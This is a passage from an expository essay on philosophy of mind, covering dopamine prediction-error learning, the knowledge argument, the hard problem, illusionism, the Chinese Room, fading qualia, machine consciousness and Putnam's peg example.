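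By 2008 Dennett had come to regret that his committee of assistants suggested a tidy bureaucracy, like a computer in which no circuit ever runs short of power. He now thought that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, which they win by becoming influential in the networks they join, and that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". Gessell and De Brigard (2018) see a problem with this in *The discontinuity of levels in cognitive science*, because the regress was supposed to end in parts that need only a mechanical description, and Dennett was now describing neurons as agents with something to gain.

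It still seems mechanical enough, because Dennett compares neurons to yeast, and a yeast cell takes in food without having any idea of food. Gessell and De Brigard's other worry is harder to answer. A psychologist draws boxes by working down from what a whole person can do, while competing neurons form alliances from the bottom up, so the boxes may not match the alliances.

### Learning from surprise

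Researchers have explained how animals learn to predict rewards at almost every level of detail. This learning depends heavily on surprise. In experiments on "blocking", a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives the same food as before. The rat still expects food after the light but learns nothing about the sound, even though the sound also comes before the food every time. This is because the light already led the rat to expect the food, so the food was no longer a surprise.

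In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology a procedure, temporal difference learning, that divides this ability into very simple operations. The learner stores a prediction for each situation, compares each prediction with what comes next, and corrects the stored number by part of the difference. The comparison is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the present situation and *s′* is the next one. V(*s*) is the learner's current prediction of all the reward still to come from *s*, and V(*s′*) is the same prediction from *s′*. The reward received between the two is *r*. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The result, δ (delta), is the prediction error, which is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. The learner then adds αδ to V(*s*), where the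 learning rate α (alpha) is the share of the error corrected each time.

Suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, a drop of juice arrives. The juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and every prediction starts at zero. Nothing signals that the light is coming, so for simplicity the prediction just before it stays at zero throughout.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
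|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the learner does not expect the juice. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to the prediction for the pause, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the light to the pause brings no juice, but the learner now predicts juice during the pause. The error at that moment is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the prediction for the light also begins to rise, although juice has never come straight after the light. With enough trials the predictions settle at 1 for the pause and 0.9 for the light. The juice then causes no error, and only the unexpected arrival of the light still does.

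If the juice is now withheld, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and the prediction for the pause drops from 1 to 0.5. If the juice returns on the next trial, it is a mild surprise again, with an error of 0.5. The calculation uses only multiplication, addition and subtraction, and no step requires knowledge of what juice is.

### What dopamine neurons do

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this arithmetic with recordings from neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects movement, motivation and learning. The monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake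 and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light. These three results correspond to the first row and the last two rows of the table. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons behaved this way.

Schultz and colleagues acknowledged the biggest gap in their explanation. For the dip to come at exactly the right moment, the brain has to keep time after the light. Their model did this with a series of signals, one for each time step, but they wrote that almost nothing was known about how the brain does it. The rule also takes the reward value, *r*, as given, so it doesn't explain how the brain decides that juice is worth having. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw as saying that this remains unclear.

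Later experiments directly changed the activity of dopamine neurons. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 study in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on these neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Other researchers found that silencing the neurons mimics a disappointment. So the signal appears to cause learning as well as accompany it, at least in these tasks.

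But dopamine neurons are a mixed population, and many don't signal reward errors. Some respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of similar value, even though the rule gives an error near zero in that case. Dopamine also helps animals learn connections between events when there is no reward at all. In one part of the brain, it rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The original account didn't predict this rise, though theorists can get it from the rule by changing how value grows as the reward gets closer. Dudhabhate and Costa remark that dopamine mostly fits the simple model in tasks that the model can solve.

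A result from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) is harder to explain with the standard rule. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, they taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Some mice waited a minute between one reward and the next tone, and others waited ten minutes. The first group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about 9, so both took roughly the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many pairings in the mice that waited longer. The standard rule doesn't explain this. A modeller can choose a larger α for the mice with longer waits, but that only builds the result into the model without explaining it.

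Burke's group favours a rival theory, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for what tends to come before rewards. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to distinguish the theories. Their mice learned that one odour was followed by water three times in four. Some mice then also got water at unannounced times, while others got the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups, half of all rewards now came after the original odour, so if the mice only looked back from rewards, both groups should have responded to that odour in the same way. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less in response to it.

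The prediction-error rule can explain the difference. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so the odour's arrival is less of an improvement and δ is smaller. But this explanation requires suitable assumptions about how mice represent the time between trials, and a version in which they keep perfect time fails. In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that mice may treat the two odours as partly the same cue, in which case the backward-looking theory also fits.

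The classic account has gained some unexpected support from research on the brain's wiring. According to Mesa, Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard stimulated a type of neuron that sends signals from the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, to the dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet after a short delay. A cell that adds its present input and subtracts what it received a moment ago is computing something close to γV(*s′*) − V(*s*). Untrained mice showed the same pattern, so the subtraction seems to be built into the circuit. The balance between the burst and the quiet might also set γ, and therefore how long an animal will wait for a reward. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning works like this, and ANCCR's proposer, Vijay Namboodiri, says the finding doesn't rule out his theory.

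New evidence also comes from people. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured dopamine in the lining of healthy volunteers' noses. As the volunteers learned, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward back to the cue, for both drinks and money. The result shows the expected pattern in humans, but because the nose is far from the striatum, it doesn't show which cells do the learning.

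Dudhabhate and Costa think that researchers will probably either greatly improve the framework or abandon it. The burst, the shift and the dip are very secure findings, but the idea that dopamine carries a single message about reward everywhere in the brain looks much less likely to survive.

### Two ways to have déjà vu

Nobody can settle this dispute by paying attention to how a pleasant surprise feels. Dennett makes the same point with déjà vu, the sense of having lived through the present moment before, which some people have taken as a sign of past lives.

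He offers a duller explanation, based on a suggestion by the psychologist Pierre Janet. Suppose that signals from the eyes travel along two channels to a detector that separates new things from familiar ones. If one channel runs a few milliseconds late, the first signal leaves a trace and the second matches it. The detector then classifies the scene as familiar, which is correct in a way. A single channel could produce the same effect, since a dying neuron, a chemical imbalance or tiredness might make the detector register a match when there is none.

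The person would have the same experience with either mechanism and would describe it the same way, but an experimenter could tell the two apart, at least in principle. Blocking the late channel should end déjà vu if Janet's suggestion is right and make no difference if the detector is misfiring by itself. Dennett presents both mechanisms as sketches, and a third may be the real one.

Dennett's other example is a painting, Bernardo Bellotto's view of Dresden. Seeing it across a gallery, he was sure that the people on the bridge had detailed clothes and faces. Close up, he found they were blobs of paint. It had seemed to him that his brain had filled in the details, but he thinks it had only formed an expectation of finding them, which is why he was so surprised. By introspection he could tell reliably enough what he seemed to see, but not how his brain had produced the effect.

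### Does explanation increase wonder?

Dennett calls consciousness "exquisitely ingenious" but not miraculous, and the prediction-error rule is an example of that kind of ingenuity. By repeating a sum that a child could do, an animal can eventually learn what a light means. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension" and credits Darwin and Turing with discovering it in a 2012 essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted on Patrick Durusau's blog. Natural selection produces intricate organisms without understanding anything. Turing saw that the clerks who then calculated for a living needed to understand arithmetic, but that one could "squeeze out the last tiny smidgens of understanding" and still get the answers. In an interview with Big Think, Dennett adds that comprehension is itself an effect of many such competences, though people usually take it to be their source.

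Dennett's favourite illustration was the termite colony. Millions of termites build a castle without a leader or a plan, and the result looks rather like the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church that Antoni Gaudí designed from the top down. Yet Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that Gaudí's brain was itself more like a termite colony than people expect. This comparison is a starting point for explaining Gaudí, but nearly all of the explanation is still missing. The hard part is how a colony of neurons comes to have a plan, and Dennett said only that researchers are working on it.

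Yudkowsky's answer to Keats in *Joy In The Merely Real* concerns attitude. He imagines a world where dragons are common and zebras are mythical, and where a certain sort of person would walk past the dragons in the zoo to chase rumours of zebras. Anyone who can enjoy only the unexplained will be disappointed by everything real, since real things can in principle be explained. This is good advice, but while it shows that wonder can survive an explanation, it doesn't show that the explanation adds any.

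In *Unweaving the Rainbow*, a 1998 book whose title comes from Keats's poem, Richard Dawkins made the stronger claim that explaining the rainbow gave people far more to marvel at than they had before. When Newton split sunlight into colours, he started a line of work that let astronomers tell what a star is made of from its light. Keats might have answered that the stars are a different subject. Someone who loved the rainbow as a sign from heaven has still lost that, even if they can now learn what stars are made of.

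Cummins's measure suggests a better argument for Dawkins's side. If an explanation is more interesting the more an ability differs from its parts, then someone who doesn't know the parts can't appreciate that difference. Anyone can see that a monkey has learned about a light, but it takes some knowledge of the mechanism to be impressed that cells with no understanding of lights or juice produced that learning. By the same measure, explanation should sometimes reduce admiration, as it did with ELIZA.

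Functional explanations have so far succeeded mostly with narrow abilities that have a clear measure of performance, such as predicting juice or holding digits in mind. The behaviourist John Watson once explained a rat's run through a maze as a chain of reflexes, each setting off the next, and Cummins notes that even this analysis proved to be of limited value. Nobody has a comparably successful account of writing a novel or changing one's mind about a friend. Functional explanation might account for these in time, but expecting it to is, for now, an extrapolation from the narrower abilities.

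We can also admire the wrong mechanism, because different procedures can give the same answers, as they can in a cash register. Researchers have three decades of dopamine recordings from inside the brain and still disagree about whether the cells' signals are based on predicting later events or looking back at earlier ones. Even an elegant decomposition that fits the behaviour is still a hypothesis about how the brain produces it.

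Admiring a mechanism is different from valuing the creature that has it. The malaria parasite keeps changing the proteins it displays on infected blood cells, which helps it evade the immune system. That is ingenious too, but nobody thinks the parasite deserves care because of it. A man with Parkinson's disease is losing dopamine neurons, the kind Schultz recorded in monkeys. The mechanism is failing, but he deserves other people's care as much as he did before.

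## Does a full account of what a mind does leave anything out?

Suppose neuroscientists could trace every step by which a monkey learns that juice follows a light. They might still not know what the juice tastes like to the monkey. Philosophers call this felt side of mental life phenomenal consciousness, and they call particular felt qualities, such as the taste of juice or the look of red, qualia. Many think an explanation of everything a mind does could still leave qualia out.

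### Bats, Mary and the hard problem

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose an animal that almost everyone believes has experiences but whose main sense is foreign to us. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth at dusk, but that tells her only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. His argument runs roughly as follows:

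1. Only a creature that can take up the bat's point of view, or one very similar, can fully understand what the bat's experience is like.
2. A physical account is objective, so creatures with quite different senses could all understand it.
3. Therefore a physical account of the bat leaves out what its experience is like.

Nagel remarks that a Martian scientist without sight could understand rainbows as physical things. The Martian would miss how they look to us, but physicists can reasonably leave that out, because the look of a rainbow is an effect on the observer and not part of the raindrops or the light. Nobody can leave it out when the effect on the observer is what needs explaining.

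He complains that nobody has any idea yet how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true. But he thinks it would be a mistake to infer that it is false, so his conclusion is more cautious than people often suppose.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, went further. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room with black-and-white books and a black-and-white television. From these she has learned all the physics, chemistry and neurophysiology there is to know, including the functional role of every brain state. Then she gets out and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson sets out the argument like this:

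1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Even so, she finds out something new about them when she gets out, so her earlier knowledge of them was incomplete.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

The words "other people" matter because Jackson's point is that Mary, on seeing the tomato, realises something about everyone she has been studying. It was true of them all along, but she had not learned it from her books. No physicalist would deny that she also has a new experience.

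In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers separates the "easy" problems, such as how the brain tells colours apart or reports its own states, from the hard problem of why any of this comes with experience. The easy problems are easy only in the sense that researchers know what a solution would look like, and he guesses that the details will take a century or two. To explain a function, a scientist only needs to find a mechanism that performs it. Someone who accepted that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, and still complained that nobody had explained how it is a gene, would have misunderstood the word "gene". But someone who accepts a full account of how the brain detects, classifies and reports red light can still ask why seeing red feels like anything, apparently without misunderstanding any words.

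Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, reduces this to three lines:

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. Therefore no physical account can explain consciousness.

He adds an argument about zombies, which in philosophy are creatures physically identical to us that have no experience. If we can coherently conceive of zombies, he argues, they are possible in the widest sense, even if the laws of nature rule them out. And if they are possible, experience must be something beyond the physical facts.

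Jackson and Chalmers both argue from a gap in what people can know or explain to a gap in what exists. In response, physicalists can deny that there is a gap in our knowledge, expect science to close it, or accept that it will never close but deny that we can conclude anything from this about what the world contains.

### What does Mary learn?

The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow think that Mary gains an ability when she sees the tomato. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it at sight. Similarly, someone who has read every book on swimming and then learns to swim gains a skill without discovering any new fact about water. This view explains why no lecture could have prepared Mary, since lectures are a poor way to acquire a skill.

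Jackson replies that Mary gains more than abilities. He imagines her remembering a lecture on whether anyone can know other people's minds, then wondering whether tomatoes really look to others the way they look to her. Her abilities stay the same while she wonders, so they can't be what she is wondering about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes another objection to the view that she gains only abilities, from the philosopher Brian Loar. Mary can now reason that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*, and people reason in this way with facts, not with skills. Mary probably gains both abilities and something more.

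Loar and others prefer to say that Mary learns to think of an old fact in a new way. Suppose a tourist knows from a map that the cathedral is north of the river. She gets lost, comes to a large building, and learns that *that* is north of the river. The building is the cathedral, so she already knew this fact, though it may well come as news to her. Similarly, Mary already knew that people looking at tomatoes were in a certain brain state, and now that she is in that state herself, she can think of it as "this".

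This is a better reply, and it accounts for Mary's surprise. But the tourist also learns other facts, such as that the cathedral is the building with the green roof. Those facts are physical, so they don't threaten physicalism. If Mary recognises her brain state by how it feels, we need to know whether the feel is a further fact about it and, if so, whether that fact is physical. Defenders reply that she recognises the state simply by being in it, without relying on a further fact about it.

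Dennett denies that Mary learns anything when she first sees colour. In a 2004 interview with Frankish, published as *Consciousness Explained*, he imagines that her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana first. He thinks she would see through it at once, because she would already have worked out what blue would look like to her. He says people find this incredible only because they have not imagined her knowing *all* the physical facts, which is about as hard as imagining someone who owns all the money in the world. He is right that this makes our intuitions about Mary less trustworthy, but it is only a weak reason to believe that she learns nothing. Even if she identified blue by checking her brain on a scanner, that would not mean she had known in advance how it looks.

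Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and became a physicalist. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he writes that the nature of the world, so far as we know it, depends on what the physical sciences describe, which is mostly functional and relational.

### Could experience simply be a brain process?

Physicalists who accept that the gap in our knowledge is permanent reply that the taste of juice may be a certain brain process in the same way that water is H₂O. Nobody could have discovered what water is by thinking about the word "water". These physicalists can add that identities don't need the sort of explanation that Chalmers demands. Once a reader learns that George Orwell was Eric Blair, it makes no sense to ask why Orwell turned up wherever Blair did. A reader who didn't know this could imagine Orwell and Blair having dinner together, but the dinner would still be impossible. On this view,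 we make the same sort of mistake when we imagine zombies.

Jackson, while he still defended the Mary argument, objected that water is a different case. Nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet just from the fact that H₂O does. But the conclusion follows if we add that H₂O is the clear, nearly tasteless stuff that fills the lakes and that people call "water". A good reasoner with enough physical information could therefore work out the truth about water. If experience is physical, Mary, who reasons very well and has all the physical information, should be able to work out the truth about experience too.

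The physicalist can answer that we pick out experiences by having them, not by a description such as "the clear stuff in lakes", so we lack the description that the deduction needs. This answer is consistent and may be true, but it means accepting an identity unlike the others in science. It also doesn't satisfy Nagel, who thought that "X is Y" is intelligible only when we have some idea of how two such different descriptions could refer to one thing. Putnam's point about octopuses also counts against identifying pain with a human brain process, so many physicalists identify it with a functional state instead.

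### Illusionism

Illusionists think the identity theorist has conceded too much. They hold that experience only seems to have a private, indescribable quality that functional accounts omit. They don't deny that people see tomatoes or suffer from toothache. In their view, a theory needs to explain why brains produce such a strong conviction that this quality exists.

Their best argument uses the zombie thought experiment against the philosopher who invented it. A zombie's brain would work exactly as ours do, so the zombie would insist that it was conscious, write poems about sunsets and publish articles on the hard problem. So if zombies are possible, brain processes alone completely explain why people say and judge that they have qualia. The belief in qualia would then be like the desert traveller's belief in a lake, which science explained away.

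Opponents of illusionism answer that a mirage is itself an experience. The traveller is wrong about the lake but not about how things look to him, and anyone who seems to herself to be in pain is in pain. Illusionists reply that "seeming" is also a matter of what the brain is disposed to judge. For example, the crowd in Bellotto's painting seemed to Dennett to have detailed clothes and faces, though his brain had probably not filled in those details.

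An illusionist, who denies that qualia exist, still has to explain how a conscious event differs from an unconscious one. Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, compares consciousness to fame. Many brain processes compete for influence. A few win, and their contents then affect memory, speech, planning and whatever the brain deals with next, while most of the others fade. Dennett insists that this influence is consciousness itself, not a cause of it. He imagines Jim, whose first novel is about to make him famous when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and nobody can think about anything else. Jim never became famous, even for a day, because the public attention never came. By the same reasoning, a brain event that had none of the usual effects could not have been briefly conscious.

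This is a substantial theory of why we can report and remember some things and not others, but Chalmers disputes that it is a theory of experience. Dennett compares people who say they can imagine zombies with someone who claims to imagine a creature that eats, grows, repairs itself and reproduces but isn't alive. Chalmers answers that vital force was proposed as an explanation, so people could drop it when they found a better one, whereas experience is one of the things that need explaining. So they disagree about what the evidence is. Chalmers includes experience itself, while Dennett includes only people's beliefs and reports about their experience, which a theory has to explain even if they are false.

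### The Tuned Deck

Dennett illustrates his suspicion with a card trick. Ralph Hull, a magician from Crooksville, Ohio, told other magicians he had a new trick called "The Tuned Deck". A spectator would take a card and put it back. Hull would riffle the pack beside his ear, pretend to listen to its vibrations, and produce the card. He did this repeatedly for expert audiences, and none of them worked it out. Some offered to buy the secret, but he wouldn't sell.

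Hull switched among several methods the magicians already knew. They failed to work this out because the word "The" in the trick's name led them to look for a single new method behind every performance. He began with a familiar method, say A. When they suspected A and acted to make it impossible the next time, he used B. When they guarded against B he used C, and later he might go back to A, since they had already ruled it out.

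Dennett suggests that Chalmers unintentionally did the same thing by announcing "*The* Hard Problem". When researchers explain how the brain detects colours, someone objects that this isn't the hard problem. Explanations of attention, memory or verbal report meet the same objection. Each objection is correct, just as it was correct that A could not explain all of Hull's performances, but it doesn't follow that all the explanations together leave something out. Dennett thinks people may have missed some of the easy problems when adding them up, and mistaken the shortfall for a mystery.

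The story shows how a convincing mystery could arise where there is none, but not that this has happened with consciousness. Dennett admits, "I cannot prove that there is no Hard Problem," but adds that Chalmers can't prove there is one either and can only appeal to intuition. That is a little unfair, because Chalmers has a general reason, not just a record of failed explanations, for expecting every functional explanation to fall short. But his reason depends on the premise that explaining function is not enough to explain consciousness, and it is hard to see what supports that premise besides the intuition.

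### The Chinese Room

A similar dispute concerns meaning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the characters' shapes against the rules and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as excellent answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols only by their shapes, and that can't supply their meaning.

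According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like a single neuron in a brain, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. But a system he was running in his head might still understand things that he didn't. If someone asked him in Chinese about his childhood, the answer would presumably not describe Searle's actual childhood.

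The example also makes the work look far too easy. A language model that uses a trillion adjustable numbers for every word needs about two trillion multiplications and additions to produce one word. A man doing one calculation a second would need more than sixty thousand years. Few of us have reliable intuitions about what such a process could or couldn't understand. The systems reply therefore blocks Searle's conclusion, but it gives no reason to think the room understands.

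Other critics wanted to put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) side with Searle, who replied that the camera only delivers more symbols. They link this to recent work by Alexander Lerchner, who traces what happens in such a robot. Sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, a converter turns those into numbers, the program works only on the numbers, and motors turn the results back into movement. This argument may also rule out human understanding, since neurons in the visual cortex have no direct contact with the objects a person sees.

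Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Bishop and Nasuto take this to show that a computation is only a description, like a map, and that a description of a mind is not a mind. Defenders of computational theories usually reply that simulating some things does reproduce them. A simulated cash register, for example, really does add. Neither Searle's example nor this reply settles whether a simulation can reproduce understanding and feeling, as it can addition, or only describe them, as it does rain.

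Bishop and Nasuto also argue that even whether a machine is adding depends partly on the observer, because physics alone doesn't settle which voltages count as a one or where the machine's boundary lies. A functionalist can accept that people decide what a cash register's digits stand for and still hold that its wheels push one another round in a certain pattern regardless of what anyone decides.

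### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers believes in the hard problem and also thinks that a silicon brain could be conscious. These views are consistent because he doubts that function *explains* experience, but thinks that, as a law of nature, the right functional organisation always brings experience with it. He defends this law with a thought experiment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

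In one thought experiment, a man is at a basketball game, enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms and suffering from a headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have. Then they replace a second, and so on, until no neurons remain. At every stage the parts affect one another as they did before, so he goes on cheering and complaining about his head. If the final system, called Robot, feels nothing, then the man's experience must have disappeared during the replacements.

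His experience might have vanished all at once. In that case, replacing a single neuron took him from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing, and surgeons could switch all his experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its replacement back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because nothing else in nature behaves like that.

The experience might instead have faded. Someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would then see only a tepid pink and hear a distant rumble, while still talking about bright red uniforms and a deafening crowd. Joe would be alert, rational and free of any mental disorder, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Chalmers finds Joe's case almost as hard to believe. He concludes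 that the experience most probably never faded, and that Robot enjoys the game as much as he does.

In Searle's version of the halfway stage, the patient realises that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice announce that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere for this horrified thought to occur, because the remaining neurons work just as they did before and the chips do just what the replaced neurons did.

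Chalmers also has a second version, in which surgeons install a silicon copy of one small part of his brain beside the original, with a switch between the two. If silicon produced different colour experiences, he would see the apple on his desk turn from red to blue and back as they flipped the switch, without noticing any change. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd, because introspection might well miss a real difference if the signal reaching the front of the brain is the same in both cases.

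Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the fading version perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness needs no particular material, then offers a way to resist it. Suppose that seeing the game is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, just as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that a brain is producing it. There is no exact point at which the thing producing it stops being a brain, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Halfway along, there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe is having the original, vivid experience, and he is definitely not having any other. So he never sees tepid pink, and replacing a single neuron never suddenly ends his experience.

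Mogensen's alternative implies that there may be no fact about whether someone is conscious at all, which many people find harder to accept than borderline cases of baldness. Although he describes his assumptions as plausible but controversial, he has shown that Chalmers's two options were not the only ones.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only systems that copy the brain's organisation finely enough to preserve everything it could do. He extends it to a case in which tiny people replace the neurons, then take over one another's jobs and keep written records until a single clerk does all the work on paper. If the records affected one another as the neurons had, Chalmers thinks the system would have experiences, though the clerk would not share them. This system is a Chinese Room that runs a copy of someone's brain. The argument does not cover a chatbot merely because it gives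 the same answers as a person, since its internal organisation may be quite different.

### Does a mind have to be alive?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on life, a position called biological naturalism, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. A living body has to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and energy within narrow limits to survive, and on this view consciousness exists to help it do so. An AI system might have something like perception or memory, but nothing in it depends on staying alive. Biological naturalists would take machine consciousness more seriously if machines became more lifelike, developed along their own paths and had richer connections to the world.

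Bishop and Nasuto also think that consciousness depends on metabolism and self-organisation, though they allow that people might one day build an artificial system with the right physical dynamics. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) goes further and starts from idealism, the doctrine that consciousness is the fundamental reality. It argues that a separate subject must have a living, self-maintaining boundary. On this view, a machine could behave exactly like a person without being one, and the paper holds that this is true of current AI.

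Every creature we are confident is conscious is alive, as biological naturalists point out, and also has a nervous system that processes a lot of information. We therefore can't tell from these examples which feature matters. The hard problem also applies to metabolism, because it is no less puzzling why regulating blood sugar should feel like anything than why detecting red light should.

In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) proposes that consciousness is a functional property that doesn't depend on what a system is made of, and plans to study how networks of communicating models come to represent themselves. Such experiments could show how a self-model arises, but not whether having one is enough for experience.

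Life may also not be an alternative to function, since keeping oneself going is something an organism does, and a machine might do it too. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, therefore treat much of the dispute as one about how detailed a functional description has to be. It could stop at the computations, include the physical causes inside the system, or cover the whole self-maintaining organism. When they tried different assumptions about current language models, the resulting probabilities of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn against reading this as an established range, but it shows how much the result depends on the level of description chosen. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) suggests using biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter, without assuming that the biological and functional views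 are fundamentally incompatible.

### How philosophers divide

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked English-language philosophers many of these questions, and 1,785 responded. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest were undecided, wanted a different answer or rejected the question.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30% |
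| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% |
| What is consciousness? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% |
| Does the Chinese Room understand Chinese? | No 67%, yes 18% |

Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical, and panpsychists hold that it is present in some form throughout nature. About a quarter of the philosophers surveyed thought zombies possible, and just over a third thought them conceivable but impossible. The shares who accept a hard problem and who accept physicalism add up to more than a hundred per cent, so some philosophers evidently accept both. Only 3 per cent thought that any AI system of the time was conscious, while 39 per cent expected that some future ones would be. They answered two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the figures may have changed. No view of what consciousness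 is comes close to a majority.

### If function is not enough

If functionalists are right, anything that reproduced the relevant organisation of a person's mind would feel what the person feels. Its pain would be as bad as the person's, and we would have the same reason to prevent it. Illusionists needn't take pain any less seriously. They can say that pain is terrible because it seizes attention, spoils everything else and makes the sufferer desperate for it to stop, and they accept that all of these effects are real.

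If experience depends on something besides function, a machine could perfectly imitate a grieving widow without feeling any grief. It would weep at the right moments and ask for company, but nothing would be going badly for it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* draws the conclusion in its title. Anyone who thinks a mind matters because of what it feels would have reason to agree, if they were sure the machine felt nothing.

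Nobody can be sure whether a machine has feelings. The widow's imitation would plead in exactly the same words whether or not it had them. Chandaria and colleagues point out that people who wrongly credit machines with feelings may spend money and grant rights at the expense of humans and animals who can suffer, while people who wrongly deny those feelings could create suffering on an enormous scale, because machines are easy to copy and can run very fast.

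## Do thoughts, reasons and persons survive an explanation in terms of neurons?

Suppose a woman gets up from her chair because she has decided to leave a party. Neurons fire in her brain and make her leg muscles contract, and a neuroscientist might one day trace every step. Her decision can then seem to have had nothing to do with her getting up. Putnam thought that people who ask whether they are just matter are really worried about this. In *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), he wrote that they fear "we may be debunked", because something mechanical might turn out to explain their behaviour. He argued, most famously with the example of a peg, that this couldn't happen and that it made no difference whether people consist of matter or "soul-stuff".

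### A square peg and a round hole

Putnam imagined a peg and a board with two holes, a square one an inch on each side and a round one an inch across. In Sober's version, in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), the peg is a cube 15/16 of an inch on each side. It fits through the square hole but not the round one.

The peg doesn't fit through the round hole for a geometric reason. Its face measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner, and the hole is only one inch wide. Tilting the peg doesn't help, because the cube's centre would still have to pass through the hole, and any flat slice through the centre has at least the area of one face, about 0.88 square inches. The hole's area is π/4, or about 0.79 square inches.

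In principle, a physicist could instead describe the peg as some 10²⁴ atoms, calculate their paths for every way of pushing it, and find that they sometimes get through the square hole and never through the round one. Putnam denied that this would explain the result, though he didn't mind people calling it a "terrible" explanation. According to Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism*, Putnam argued that an explanation has to bring out the relevant features, here the rigidity, sizes and shapes of the peg and board, and that the calculation would obscure them. Anyone who knows these features also knows that a copper peg of the same size and shape would behave the same way, which the calculation for a wooden peg doesn't reveal.

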